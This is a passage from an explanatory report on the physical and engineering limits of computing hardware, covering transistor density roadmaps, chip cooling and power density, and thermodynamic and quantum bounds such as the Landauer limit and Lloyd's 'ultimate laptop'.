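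TSMC will follow with a process called A16. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company expects volume production in 2027 and a 7 to 10% gain in chip density. New metals for wiring are further off. In June 2026 Intel presented long-term research in which air gaps between ruthenium test wires reduced capacitance by up to 35%.

### Printing the patterns, and paying for it

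Manufacturers print circuits with light. The finest pitch that a single exposure can print is

pitch = 2k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. Today's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33. Their theoretical limit is 20.5 nanometres, and in practice manufacturers run into trouble well before that. They can print a finer pattern in two or more interleaved exposures, but each one costs time and money and adds a chance of error. WikiChip estimated that TSMC's first 3-nanometre process, N3B, needed 25 EUV exposures, nearly 80% more than the generation before. N3E needs about 19. To get there, as James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, explains, TSMC gave up part of the density gain.

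New High-NA machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which lowers the limit to 12.3 nanometres. Intel plans to use them for its next major process, 14A. TSMC has no plans to use them through 2029 because they are "very, very expensive", according to its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang.

Moore's trend broke long ago if it is measured by falling cost. Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, dates the end of falling cost per transistor to 2011. The step from N3 to N2 looks no better. Press reports put the price of an N2 wafer (the silicon disc that holds many chips) at $30,000, while Jones estimated that N3 wafers sold for under $20,000. That is at least 1.5 times the price for 1.15 times the density, so each transistor would cost at least 30% more. Jones thought $30,000 was too high for large customers, but the price would have to be about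 $23,000 or less to keep the cost per transistor from rising.

Customers still buy the new processes because the transistors use less power. TSMC says N2P uses 36% less power than N3E at the same speed. For a data centre short of electricity, this may be worth more than cheap transistors, but for forty years computers became cheaper because transistors did.

### Transistors on top of transistors

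Circuits need both n-type and p-type transistors, which have always sat side by side with a gap between them. Stacking one on the other removes the gap and, in theory, halves the footprint. So far only laboratories have done it. TSMC built a working stacked inverter at a 48-nanometre gate pitch in 2024, and Intel showed one at 45 nanometres in June 2026. An inverter is the simplest logic circuit, with two transistors.

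IBM announced its version, the nanostack, the same month. IBM makes the two layers separately, bonds them with a thin insulating film, and staggers the transistors like bricks. It gave a figure of nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of its 2021 prototype. If a fingernail still means 150 square millimetres, as it did in IBM's 2021 announcement, this comes to about 650 million per square millimetre, roughly twice TechInsights' estimate for N2. But IBM's evidence is limited to successful bonding, channels that it could tune separately, and inverters that switched as expected. The density is what the design would allow, and the gains of 50% in performance or 70% in energy efficiency are also projections.

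IBM expects production of nanostack chips in five years at the earliest. According to IBM's *What is a nanostack?*, the technology still needs a bonding film that conducts heat well enough, better ways to inspect buried layers, and design software that can handle three dimensions. Wires at a pitch below 18 nanometres also have to reach both levels of the stack. Imec is more cautious and expects the first stacked process in 2034, according to DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a Turkish summary of its roadmap.

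Stacking more layers of transistors would increase density without making any transistor smaller. Flash memory already has hundreds of layers, but its manufacturers can etch through many of them in one step. Each layer of logic needs its own precise printing, so the cost rises almost in proportion to the number of transistors. Each added layer also makes it harder to remove heat.

### Channels a few atoms thick

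Some materials form sheets less than a nanometre thick that conduct well because they lack the rough surfaces that impede current in very thin silicon. The main reason to use them is that they would allow shorter gates. For a sheet 0.7 nanometres thick, the formula above gives a λ of about 1 nanometre and a gate length of 5 or 6 nanometres, close to the length at which tunnelling takes over.

In June 2026 Anton Persson, Tara Peña and colleagues published a study in *Nature Nanotechnology* of transistors made from ribbons of such materials, including tungsten disulfide. They narrowed the channel to 25 nanometres, according to Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?*. The result shows that narrow ribbons of these materials work as transistors, though imec's silicon sheet is narrower, at 17 nanometres. Persson and Peña said that making billions of them reliably at a sensible price is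 often the much harder step.

Whole circuits made with atom-thin materials are at an early stage. The first atom-thin microprocessor, from 2017, had 115 transistors. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of the field, compares the most advanced ones in transistor count to the Intel 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300, and finds them about 100 times slower than silicon chips of that size. *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node* (2026) considers using atom-thin channels in stacked transistors for a process that imec's roadmap places in 2043.

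### How much has Moore's law slowed?

The average number of transistors on computer processors (CPUs) has fallen behind the pace of doubling every two years, according to a graph published in October 2026 by Jonathan Koomey, a researcher known for work on the energy efficiency of computers. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plots the average for each year from 1975 to 2025 and concludes that "Moore's law is definitely slowing". The database behind the graph, a joint project with MIT, went public on 17 November and also covers graphics processors (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). Neither post gives the size of the shortfall.

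The graph is good evidence that typical CPUs have fallen behind, but weaker evidence about the limits of manufacturing. A yearly average mixes small, cheap chips with large ones, and a single trend line through fifty years cannot show when a slowdown began. Transistor counts on the largest chips grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2000. They doubled every 2.05 years from the 4004 to the Pentium 4 in 2000, which had 42 million transistors, and every 2.07 years from then to Apple's M3 Max in 2023, which had 92 billion. The M3 Max kept pace partly because it includes graphics and AI circuits that used to be on separate chips, so it is not a CPU in the old sense.

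Density removes that ambiguity. TSMC's published gains and WikiChip's figures, together with the roadmap that Tom's Hardware reported, give the following for logic:

| TSMC processes | Years | Gain in logic density | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015–2018 | 3.0 times | 1.9 years |
| N5 to N2 | 2020–2025 | 1.9 times | 5.5 years |
| N2 to A13 (planned) | 2025–2029 | 1.3 times | about 10 years |

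The slowdown is large, even though companies may announce conservative numbers and the last row leaves out the separate line of processes with backside power. It is also worse than Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, suggested in 2023. TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore's Law* reports that he put the doubling time for transistors at about three years.

Imec's roadmap runs to 2046. Finer wires alone could multiply density by about 3.2, according to DonanımHaber, and stacking and better cell design could bring the total gain to 10 or 12 times. If the industry achieves all of this in twenty years, density will double about every six years, whereas the old pace would have multiplied it by a thousand over the same period.

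## How much heat can be removed from a chip?

A chip can use extra transistors only if it can get rid of the heat they produce. The transistors sit in a thin layer on one face of the chip, and nearly all of their heat leaves through the silicon behind them, which is about three-quarters of a millimetre thick. The heat then passes through a soft thermal interface material, which fills the microscopic gaps between the silicon and the metal pressed against it. In an AI server, that metal is usually a cold plate, a copper block with liquid running through narrow channels. The warmed liquid flows to a heat exchanger, where a second loop picks up the heat and carries it outdoors.

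### Thermal resistance

Heat flows from hot to cold, at a rate roughly proportional to the temperature difference. The thermal resistance R of the route is the number of degrees (kelvin) it takes to push one watt through it, so for a chip that gives off power P

chip temperature = coolant temperature + P × R

NVIDIA designs its newest racks for coolant that arrives at 45 °C. *Space-CIM* (2026), a study of AI chips for spacecraft, takes 95 °C as the safe limit for a GPU and 85 °C for the memory stacked beside it. The GPU can therefore run at most 50 kelvin hotter than the coolant. If the thermal resistance R between them is 0.03 kelvin per watt, the GPU can sustain at most 50/0.03, or about 1,670 watts. A 1,400-watt chip would run at 87 °C, but a 2,300-watt chip would reach 114 °C, so it would have to lower its clock rate and voltage. To run it at full speed, engineers would need to reduce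 R to about 0.022.

The resistances of the layers add up, so the layer with the highest resistance matters most. Multiplying each resistance by the chip's area gives a figure that doesn't depend on the chip's size. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design study for a robot's processor, assumes 0.38 K·cm²/W for the interface material and a copper plate 1.5 millimetres thick, which adds 0.04. The silicon adds about 0.06. The interface material therefore accounts for about 80% of the total, although it is probably the thinnest of the three layers. The largest AI chips have about 17 square centimetres of silicon, so 0.022 kelvin per watt allows them 0.37 K·cm²/W for the whole route. This interface material alone would use all of that. A layer of indium solder 0.2 millimetres thick would have a resistance of only about 0.025 K·cm²/W, plus a little at each surface.

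These sums assume that the chip heats evenly, but its busiest circuits run hotter than the rest. If a round block of radius a gives off q more heat per unit area than its surroundings, its centre is hotter by roughly

q × a / k

where k is the thermal conductivity of silicon, about 120 W/(m·K) when warm. A block one millimetre across with an extra 500 watts per square centimetre is about 21 kelvin hotter than the silicon around it. If the block were a tenth as wide, the difference would be only 2 kelvin. Designers can therefore reduce hot spots by breaking up busy blocks and scattering the pieces among cooler circuits. Liu (2026), in *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers*, works on the cold plate instead, with software that redesigns its channels to send more cooling to the hottest parts of an NVIDIA module.

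### Power density since 2004

The 115-watt Pentium 4 of 2004 had a power density of 103 watts per square centimetre, assuming an area of 112 square millimetres, Intel's figure for a chip in the same family.

NVIDIA lists the maximum power of its AI chips as 700 watts for Hopper (the H100 generation), 1,200 for Blackwell and 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra. Both Blackwell models have two pieces of silicon, each about 8.6 square centimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The next chip, Rubin, has the same layout. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet assumes 1,800 watts for Rubin in one set of benchmarks, but *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* (Tom's Hardware) puts the final rating at 2,300, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, from the cloud provider CUDO Compute, lists the same figure.

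| Chip | Year | Power (W) | Silicon area (cm²) | Power density (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4, 3.8 GHz | 2004 | 115 | 1.12 | 103 |
| NVIDIA Hopper | 2022 | 700 | 8.1 | 86 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 1,400 | about 17 | about 80 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 | about 17 | about 135 |

The heat densities of the AI chips are somewhat too high, because their power ratings include the memory next to the processor. Even with this overestimate, a Blackwell Ultra gives off less heat per square centimetre than the Pentium 4, the chip that ended the race for higher clock speeds. Rubin gives off about 30% more than the Pentium 4. It uses 20 times the power mainly because it has 15 times the silicon area.

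Power density may rise faster from here. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) reports projected current densities of at least 3 amperes per square millimetre by 2028. At today's 0.6 to 0.8 volts, that is 180 to 240 watts per square centimetre. Delivering that much current also produces heat. A 1,400-watt chip at 0.7 volts draws 2,000 amperes, and a path to the chip with a resistance of only 0.0001 ohms would turn 400 watts into heat. This is why engineers want to move the voltage regulators from beside the processor to directly underneath it.

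Power per rack has risen much more than power per square centimetre. Zahner and colleagues put ordinary racks at 10 to 30 kilowatts, NVIDIA's Blackwell racks at about 120, and its planned Kyber racks at more than 1,000. NVIDIA rates its current Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts. Water that warms by 10 kelvin has to flow at about 325 litres a minute to carry away that much heat. Air that warms by 20 kelvin would have to blow through the whole front of the rack at nearly 30 kilometres an hour. NVIDIA therefore cools these racks entirely with liquid, without fans.

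### Dark silicon

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay switched off to save power, and dim silicon is the part that runs, but slowly. If power density rises 1.4 times with each full shrink and the cooling stays the same, the share of the chip that can run at once falls to 71% after one generation, 50% after two and 35% after three. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) gives a steeper decline, to half of the cores after two generations and a quarter after three. In that case the third shrink would not increase the number of running cores, because the chip would have twice as many cores but could run only half as large a share of them. In 2014 Markov reported a forecast that 99% of a chip would soon be dark.

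A comparison of the Pentium 4 with Blackwell Ultra suggests that this did not happen to AI chips. Blackwell Ultra has about 108 times as many transistors per square millimetre but a lower power density, so each transistor uses about 1/137 as much power. Smaller transistors and shorter wires should have cut the capacitance per transistor by about 10 times. Voltage fell from about 1.35 volts to perhaps 0.75, which cuts power by a factor of about 3, and the clock rate roughly halved. Together these changes explain a factor of about 64. The remaining factor of two includes both the Pentium 4's heavy leakage and any increase in idle transistors. This estimate is rough, but a factor of two is far too small for 99% of the chip to be dark.

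Most of the saving not due to smaller transistors came from running chips at a lower voltage and clock rate. Designers also fill space with circuits that would be idle most of the time anyway. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives the example of engines that each run only one kind of task, and argues that memory should also be idle most of the time. About half of a CPU's power goes into its on-chip memory, so algorithms that fetch data less often leave more power for arithmetic.

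### The heat of stacked chips

Stacking layers adds transistors without adding surface for cooling. If ten layers each give off 100 watts per square centimetre and the coolant touches only the top surface, 1,000 watts must leave through each square centimetre of it.

The inner layers have a second problem, because their heat has to cross the layers above them. With n layers that each give off q per unit area, and a resistance r between neighbours, the bottom layer is hotter than the top one by

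q × r × n(n − 1)/2

Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly quadruples the temperature difference. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) uses a conductivity of about 1.6 W/(m·K) for the interface between bonded layers, around 1/75 that of silicon. If each interface is 5 micrometres thick, r is about 0.03 K·cm²/W, or 0.035 including the thinned silicon. The bottom of the ten-layer stack would then be about 160 kelvin hotter than the top, more than three times the 50 kelvin available, even if the top were at the coolant's temperature. At 10 watts per square centimetre per layer, the difference would be only 16 kelvin.

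That is why the first products stack memory, which gives off much less heat than logic. In the same paper's simulation of four layers of memory and one layer of logic under strong liquid cooling, the peak temperature stayed below 75 °C.

Huawei has gone further and put logic on both layers of a phone processor, the Kirin 2026. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, Tingbo He (2026) reports the company's own measurements. Transistor density rose by 55%, but the AI block used 66% less power than its flat predecessor at the same speed, and its power density was 73% lower. The signal processor used 25% less power, but its footprint shrank by 40%, so its power density rose by 24%.

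Huawei attributes the savings to shorter wires and lower voltage, and for the AI block the lower voltage and clock rate seem to matter most. The voltage there fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and the clock rate by 63%, which would cut power by 84% if nothing else had changed. Since power fell by only 66%, the new block must switch about twice as much capacitance per cycle, which means it does the same work with more transistors running more slowly. At full speed it does 2.4 times as much work as the old block and has a higher power density. So stacking can make a chip cooler if designers use the extra transistors to do the same work at a lower clock rate. However, this evidence comes from a phone chip, which gives off only a few watts and has two layers rather than ten.

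### Cooling inside the chip

The simplest improvement is to remove some of the layers between silicon and coolant. In one design, jets built into the chip's lid spray liquid directly onto the silicon. Purdue Research Foundation's *Ultra compact and thin lid integrated impingement multijets manifold for on-chip cooling* puts the design's capacity at up to 300 watts per square centimetre. TSMC has removed more than 3 kilowatts of heat from a single package with direct liquid cooling, according to Electronics Cooling's *In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (2025).

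Channels etched into the silicon bring the liquid within about a tenth of a millimetre of the transistors. *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) reports that van Erp and colleagues removed more than 1,000 watts per square centimetre this way. In 2025 a team at Peking University reported removing 3,000 watts per square centimetre using only 0.9 watts per square centimetre of pumping power, according to Babar (2025), in *Next-Gen Cooling*.

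The figure of 3,000 watts per square centimetre is of little use for processors. Electronics For You's *Three layer microfluidic device cools small electronics* reports that the device warmed by up to 65 kelvin at 1,000 watts per square centimetre, a thermal resistance of 0.065 K·cm²/W. At that resistance, 3,000 watts per square centimetre would heat the chip by 195 kelvin, which is too much for processor logic. The team's main target is power electronics made of gallium nitride or silicon carbide, which can run hotter. If a processor could warm by only 50 kelvin, the same cooler would remove about 770 watts per square centimetre, nearly six times Rubin's average.

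Liquid loses a lot of pressure in narrow etched channels, and it warms up as it flows, so the far end of the chip runs hotter. In a stack, channels between the layers would give each layer its own coolant, but the vertical connections would then have to be as long as the channels are deep, perhaps 100 micrometres. Huawei's folded circuits are worthwhile because their vertical connections are only a few micrometres long.

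Two-phase cooling lets the liquid boil. A gram of water absorbs about 2,260 joules when it boils away, compared with 42 when it warms by 10 kelvin. But if a surface gives off too much heat, a film of steam covers and insulates it. On a plain surface in still water, this happens at a little over 100 watts per square centimetre, less than Rubin's average. Forcing the liquid through small channels raises the limit several-fold. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (Zhou, Zhou and Yue, 2026) still classes two-phase cooling as an emerging technique.

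Diamond conducts heat up to about 18 times as well as warm silicon. Replacing the silicon in the hot-spot example with diamond would shrink the 21-kelvin difference to about 1 kelvin. In 2012, the US defence research agency DARPA began a programme that aimed to remove 1,000 watts per square centimetre from military electronics by combining diamond with channel cooling. Real gains are smaller than diamond's conductivity alone would give, because the boundary between diamond and other materials resists the flow of heat. Diamond only spreads the heat, so a liquid still has to carry it away.

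### Physics, engineering and cost

For a single layer of transistors, physics allows far more heat removal than any product uses. A tenth of a millimetre of silicon has a thermal resistance of about 0.008 K·cm²/W, so a temperature difference of 50 kelvin could push 6,000 watts per square centimetre through it, 45 times Rubin's average. Closing that gap would take better interfaces, coolant channels and pumps. But in tall stacks of fast logic, the temperature difference inside the stack would remain even with a perfect cooler on top.

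Cost limits how much heat chipmakers remove well before physics does. With coolant at 35 °C instead of 45 °C, the GPU in the first example would have a temperature difference of 60 kelvin between chip and coolant instead of 50, and could use 20% more power. NVIDIA chose the warmer coolant because in many climates outdoor air can cool it without compressors. NVIDIA estimates that the electricity saved can run up to 10% more racks. It also says that operators who run their racks below maximum power can fit up to 30% more GPUs into the same power budget. These customers are short of electricity, and better cooling does little to reduce the energy per operation, so they get more computing from running more chips at lower power than from running each at its thermal limit.

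## How far is today's hardware from the limits of physics?

The energy used per operation determines how much computing a data centre can do with a fixed power supply. The remaining room for improvement depends on which limit is considered. Silicon designs of today's kind could probably become about 75 times as efficient as 2026 chips, give or take a factor of five. Any computer that erases bits must release a minimum amount of heat per bit, and current chips release thousands of times that amount each time a transistor switches. Quantum mechanics and relativity also limit the speed of any machine of a given mass, and that limit is more than thirty orders of magnitude beyond today's hardware.

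### The ceiling for silicon

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum number of operations per joule that silicon processors could reach. (CMOS is the standard way of building logic from pairs of n-type and p-type transistors.) They assumed 4-bit numbers, about the lowest-precision format that people have used to train neural networks, and added the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They left out leakage because in modern transistors it would usually be at least ten times smaller than the other two.

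The estimate starts with the energy of one switch. The Landauer limit, the least heat released by erasing one bit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor that holds its state reliably needs 10 to 100 times more, so the estimate allows a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

Next they estimated the number of switches per operation. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers takes 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 to allow for better design. About a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a typical cycle, so an operation takes at least 30 switches. Real chips also need control circuitry. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve that arithmetic, that third is about ten times the 4,800 or so transistors in a bare 16-bit multiplier. Applying the same tenfold overhead to the 300 transistors,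 and assuming they all switch, gives the upper end of the range, 3,000 switches.

The energy lost in wires is the product of the capacitance per metre, the length of wire per transistor, the number of wires and the square of the voltage.

| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches (and wires) per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 20 pF per metre | 200 pF per metre |
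| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The transistors alone would allow between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, and the wires alone between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹. (The paper prints a narrower range for the wires, which is what the formula gives if the voltage isn't squared, but its final estimate fits the squared version.) Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten, or a factor of five either way.

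The H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second using 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one, so the ceiling for 16-bit work is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

The H100 came out in 2022. The paper cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for GPU energy efficiency, and on that trend a 2026 chip is 2.8 times as efficient as an H100. That puts it a factor of about 75 from the limit, with a range of 15 to 370. At the same pace, chips would reach the limit in 17 years.

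The true ceiling for silicon is probably lower than the central estimate. The shortest wires in the table assume a gate 0.5 nanometres long, one repeating unit of the silicon crystal, but electrons tunnel freely through gates shorter than about 5 nanometres. At 0.1 volts, the 60-millivolt rule limits a transistor's on-current to at most 46 times its off-current. If wires instead stay at 190 nanometres per transistor and the voltage stays at 0.5 volts, with middle values for everything else, the headroom over the H100 shrinks from a factor of 207 to about 45. Wire capacitance per metre did not change between 2007 and 2022. If it never improves either, the headroom over the H100 is about 15, and a 2026 chip has only a factor of about five left.

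However, Ho and colleagues left out several designs that might beat their ceiling, such as analog circuits, optical wiring and reversible logic, which recovers the energy in its wires instead of turning it into heat.

Using 16-bit arithmetic, a machine running at Modis's 2006 ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP/s would draw about 7 terawatts at the H100's efficiency, around twice the world's average electricity consumption. At silicon's estimated efficiency limit, it would draw about 34 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. The limit on total speed would then be how much power someone is willing to supply.

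Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000. But even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity at that rate would power at most about 10²² 16-bit operations at silicon's efficiency ceiling.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that erasing a bit must release. To erase a bit means to set it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible starting states end up as one. But the microscopic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference between them has to go somewhere. It ends up in something nobody keeps track of, usually the random motion of nearby atoms, and the number W of states those atoms could be in must at least double. Their entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant,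 so it rises by at least k ln 2. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat

Q = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A slow enough process can reach this minimum, as a single gas molecule in a box shows. Suppose the molecule represents 0 in the left half of the box and 1 in the right half, with a partition between them. We can erase the bit by removing the partition and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The molecule's average pressure is kT/V, where V is the volume it can move in, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which leaves the box as heat. Markov notes that experimenters confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012.

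Only operations that lose information have to release this heat. An AND gate loses information because three of its four input combinations give 0, while a NOT gate's input can always be recovered from its output. Ordinary chips lose information at nearly every gate.

An H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the Landauer limit. On the trend above, a 2026 chip uses about 90 million times the limit. But one operation has to erase many bits. If a tenth of the 4,800 transistors in a bare multiplier switch and each switch erases one bit, the minimum for the operation is 480 times the Landauer limit, and the 2026 chip uses about 180,000 times that minimum. This is consistent with *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a summary of the magazine's October article *How far can we push computing?*, which reports that today's chips operate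 at less than a million times the Landauer minimum.

Most of that gap comes from the energy each switch uses, and a smaller part from extra switches. If a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, an H100 makes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. This is about 15,000 per operation, 30 times as many as the multiplication itself needs. Each switch, including its wire, uses 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 17,000 times the Landauer limit.

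### Why real circuits stay far above it

Thermal noise is one reason today's chips operate far above the Landauer limit. Heat makes electrons move randomly, and the chance that they push a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors running at 1.83 billion cycles per second, so there are about 5 × 10²⁷ opportunities a year for noise to flip a bit. Limiting errors to one a year takes a barrier of about 64 kT, some 90 times the Landauer limit.

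In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, a 2014 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, DeBenedictis put the thermal limit at 40 to 100 kT, depending on how reliable the circuit has to be. Ho and colleagues allow as little as about 7 kT per switch. At that energy, noise would flip roughly one bit in 1,400, so chips would need heavy error correction to reach it.

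Charging wires takes far more energy than overcoming noise does. DeBenedictis put the energy of a logic operation with a typical length of wire at about 50,000 kT. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that wire to 0.7 volts and discharging it uses about 5,700 kT, even though it takes only about 200 electrons. Leakage keeps the voltage from being lowered much further.

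Longer wires use even more energy. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), sending one bit across a chip takes 600, and reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations. Ho and colleagues' ceiling counts only wires as short as those inside the arithmetic unit, so a chip that often fetches data from memory would stay well below it.

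The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a cold computer can erase bits with less energy. In September 2026 physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported a memory bit made from a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor at 4.2 kelvin. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* puts its energy at about five times the Landauer limit for that temperature. The team measured losses while pushing the whirlpool back and forth and used simulations to estimate the energy needed for an actual erasure. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the team had not measured work at all. The figure also excludes the energy used for refrigeration. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to pump one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin up to room temperature, which brings the total to five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators need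 several times more work.

Today's hardware looks even further from the limit when we measure learning instead of switching. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring AI systems by how many bits of structure about their environment they retain per joule. The Landauer scale for this measure is 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. A training run that used 10 gigawatt-hours and produced a model of 10¹³ bits would store at most 0.3 bits per joule, 21 powers of ten below that scale. Takahashi and Hayashi call such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

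Their version of the limit also holds only if the total energy includes the energy needed to wipe memory for reuse. A system supplied with memory that is already blank can record information while producing almost no heat.

### What quantum mechanics and relativity allow

A bit that changes has to move to a state that is clearly distinguishable from the old one, and quantum mechanics limits how fast that can happen. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the time is at least

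t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant and E the system's average energy above its lowest possible value. The proof is short. A quantum state is a sum of components with definite energies, and a component with energy Eₙ rotates like a clock hand, Eₙ/h times per second. The state is fully distinguishable from its starting point when the hands, weighted by the probability pₙ of each component, cancel out. Both Σ pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h) and Σ pₙ sin(2πEₙt/h) are then zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component and adding up, the sines vanish and leave 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which is the bound.

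A machine that runs through a long sequence of distinct states can reach only half that rate, about 3 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. The energy an H100 uses for one switch would allow a switching time of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, but the chip's clock cycle is 160 million times longer. Even a switch that used only the Landauer energy could flip 17 trillion times per second, so heat limits chip speed long before this bound does.

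The physicist Hans Bremermann had suggested a similar limit in 1962, taking E to be the entire energy of the computer's mass, mc². Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, gives it as mc²/h, or about 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. Gorelik adds a correction for serial computers, which work one step at a time. Each step takes at least as long as light needs to cross the machine, and a machine too small for its mass collapses into a black hole. Together these constraints limit any serial computer, whatever its mass, to about 10⁴³ steps per second.

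Memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived it from thought experiments about dropping objects into black holes. As Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, explains, an object of total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most

S = 2πER/ħc

in units of k, where ħ is h/2π and c the speed of light. Dividing by ln 2 gives the number of bits. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere this comes to about 10⁴² bits. Bekenstein (2014), in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, conceded that the bound is not strong enough to be of practical use in limiting a planned computer memory.

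Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) combines such limits in an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass-energy went into computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory would hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows, because Lloyd counted the states that radiation in such a box can have.

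The MIT Technology Review article puts current technology about 35 orders of magnitude below its theoretical speed limit. Dividing Lloyd's figure by the 10¹⁵ operations per second of a single H100 gives the same gap. But Lloyd counted elementary logical operations, so transistor switches are the better comparison, which reduces the gap to between 31 and 32 orders of magnitude.

Nobody knows how to build anything close to the ultimate laptop. It would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. It would have to get rid of its errors as heat at a rate of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. In ordinary computers, almost all the energy is locked in the mass of their atoms, and each bit uses many electrons for reliability.

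Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored a bit on every atomic nucleus and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second without exploding. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if only one operation in ten billion erased a bit, the kilogram would give off 3 gigawatts. At 10¹² bits per second, reading or writing its full memory of 10²³ bits would take thousands of years.

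Quantum computers reach the Margolus-Levitin bound, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), but only if the bound's energy term, E, counts just the energy of the interactions that carry out the logic. Matching the bound does not make these computers fast, because they run at low energies so that engineers can control them.

Energy alone may not limit computing speed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes theoretical quantum systems whose rate of computing steps grows without limit relative to their energy. Jordan argues that a firm bound also requires assuming limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. This weakens the derivation of Lloyd's figure, but that figure is so far beyond today's chips that the weakness doesn't matter to anyone building one.

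### Loose and tight limits

Markov calls a limit loose if technology remains far from it and tight if it constrains what engineers can build. In Markov's view, first-principles limits on energy and power are mostly very loose, while engineering limits are tighter but engineers can often get around them. For example, standard optics implied that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers used it for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations anyway, partly by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right. That limit depended on the assumption that a mask must look like the pattern it prints. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate depends on the same kind of assumption, that a chip turns the energy in its wires into heat every time it switches them.

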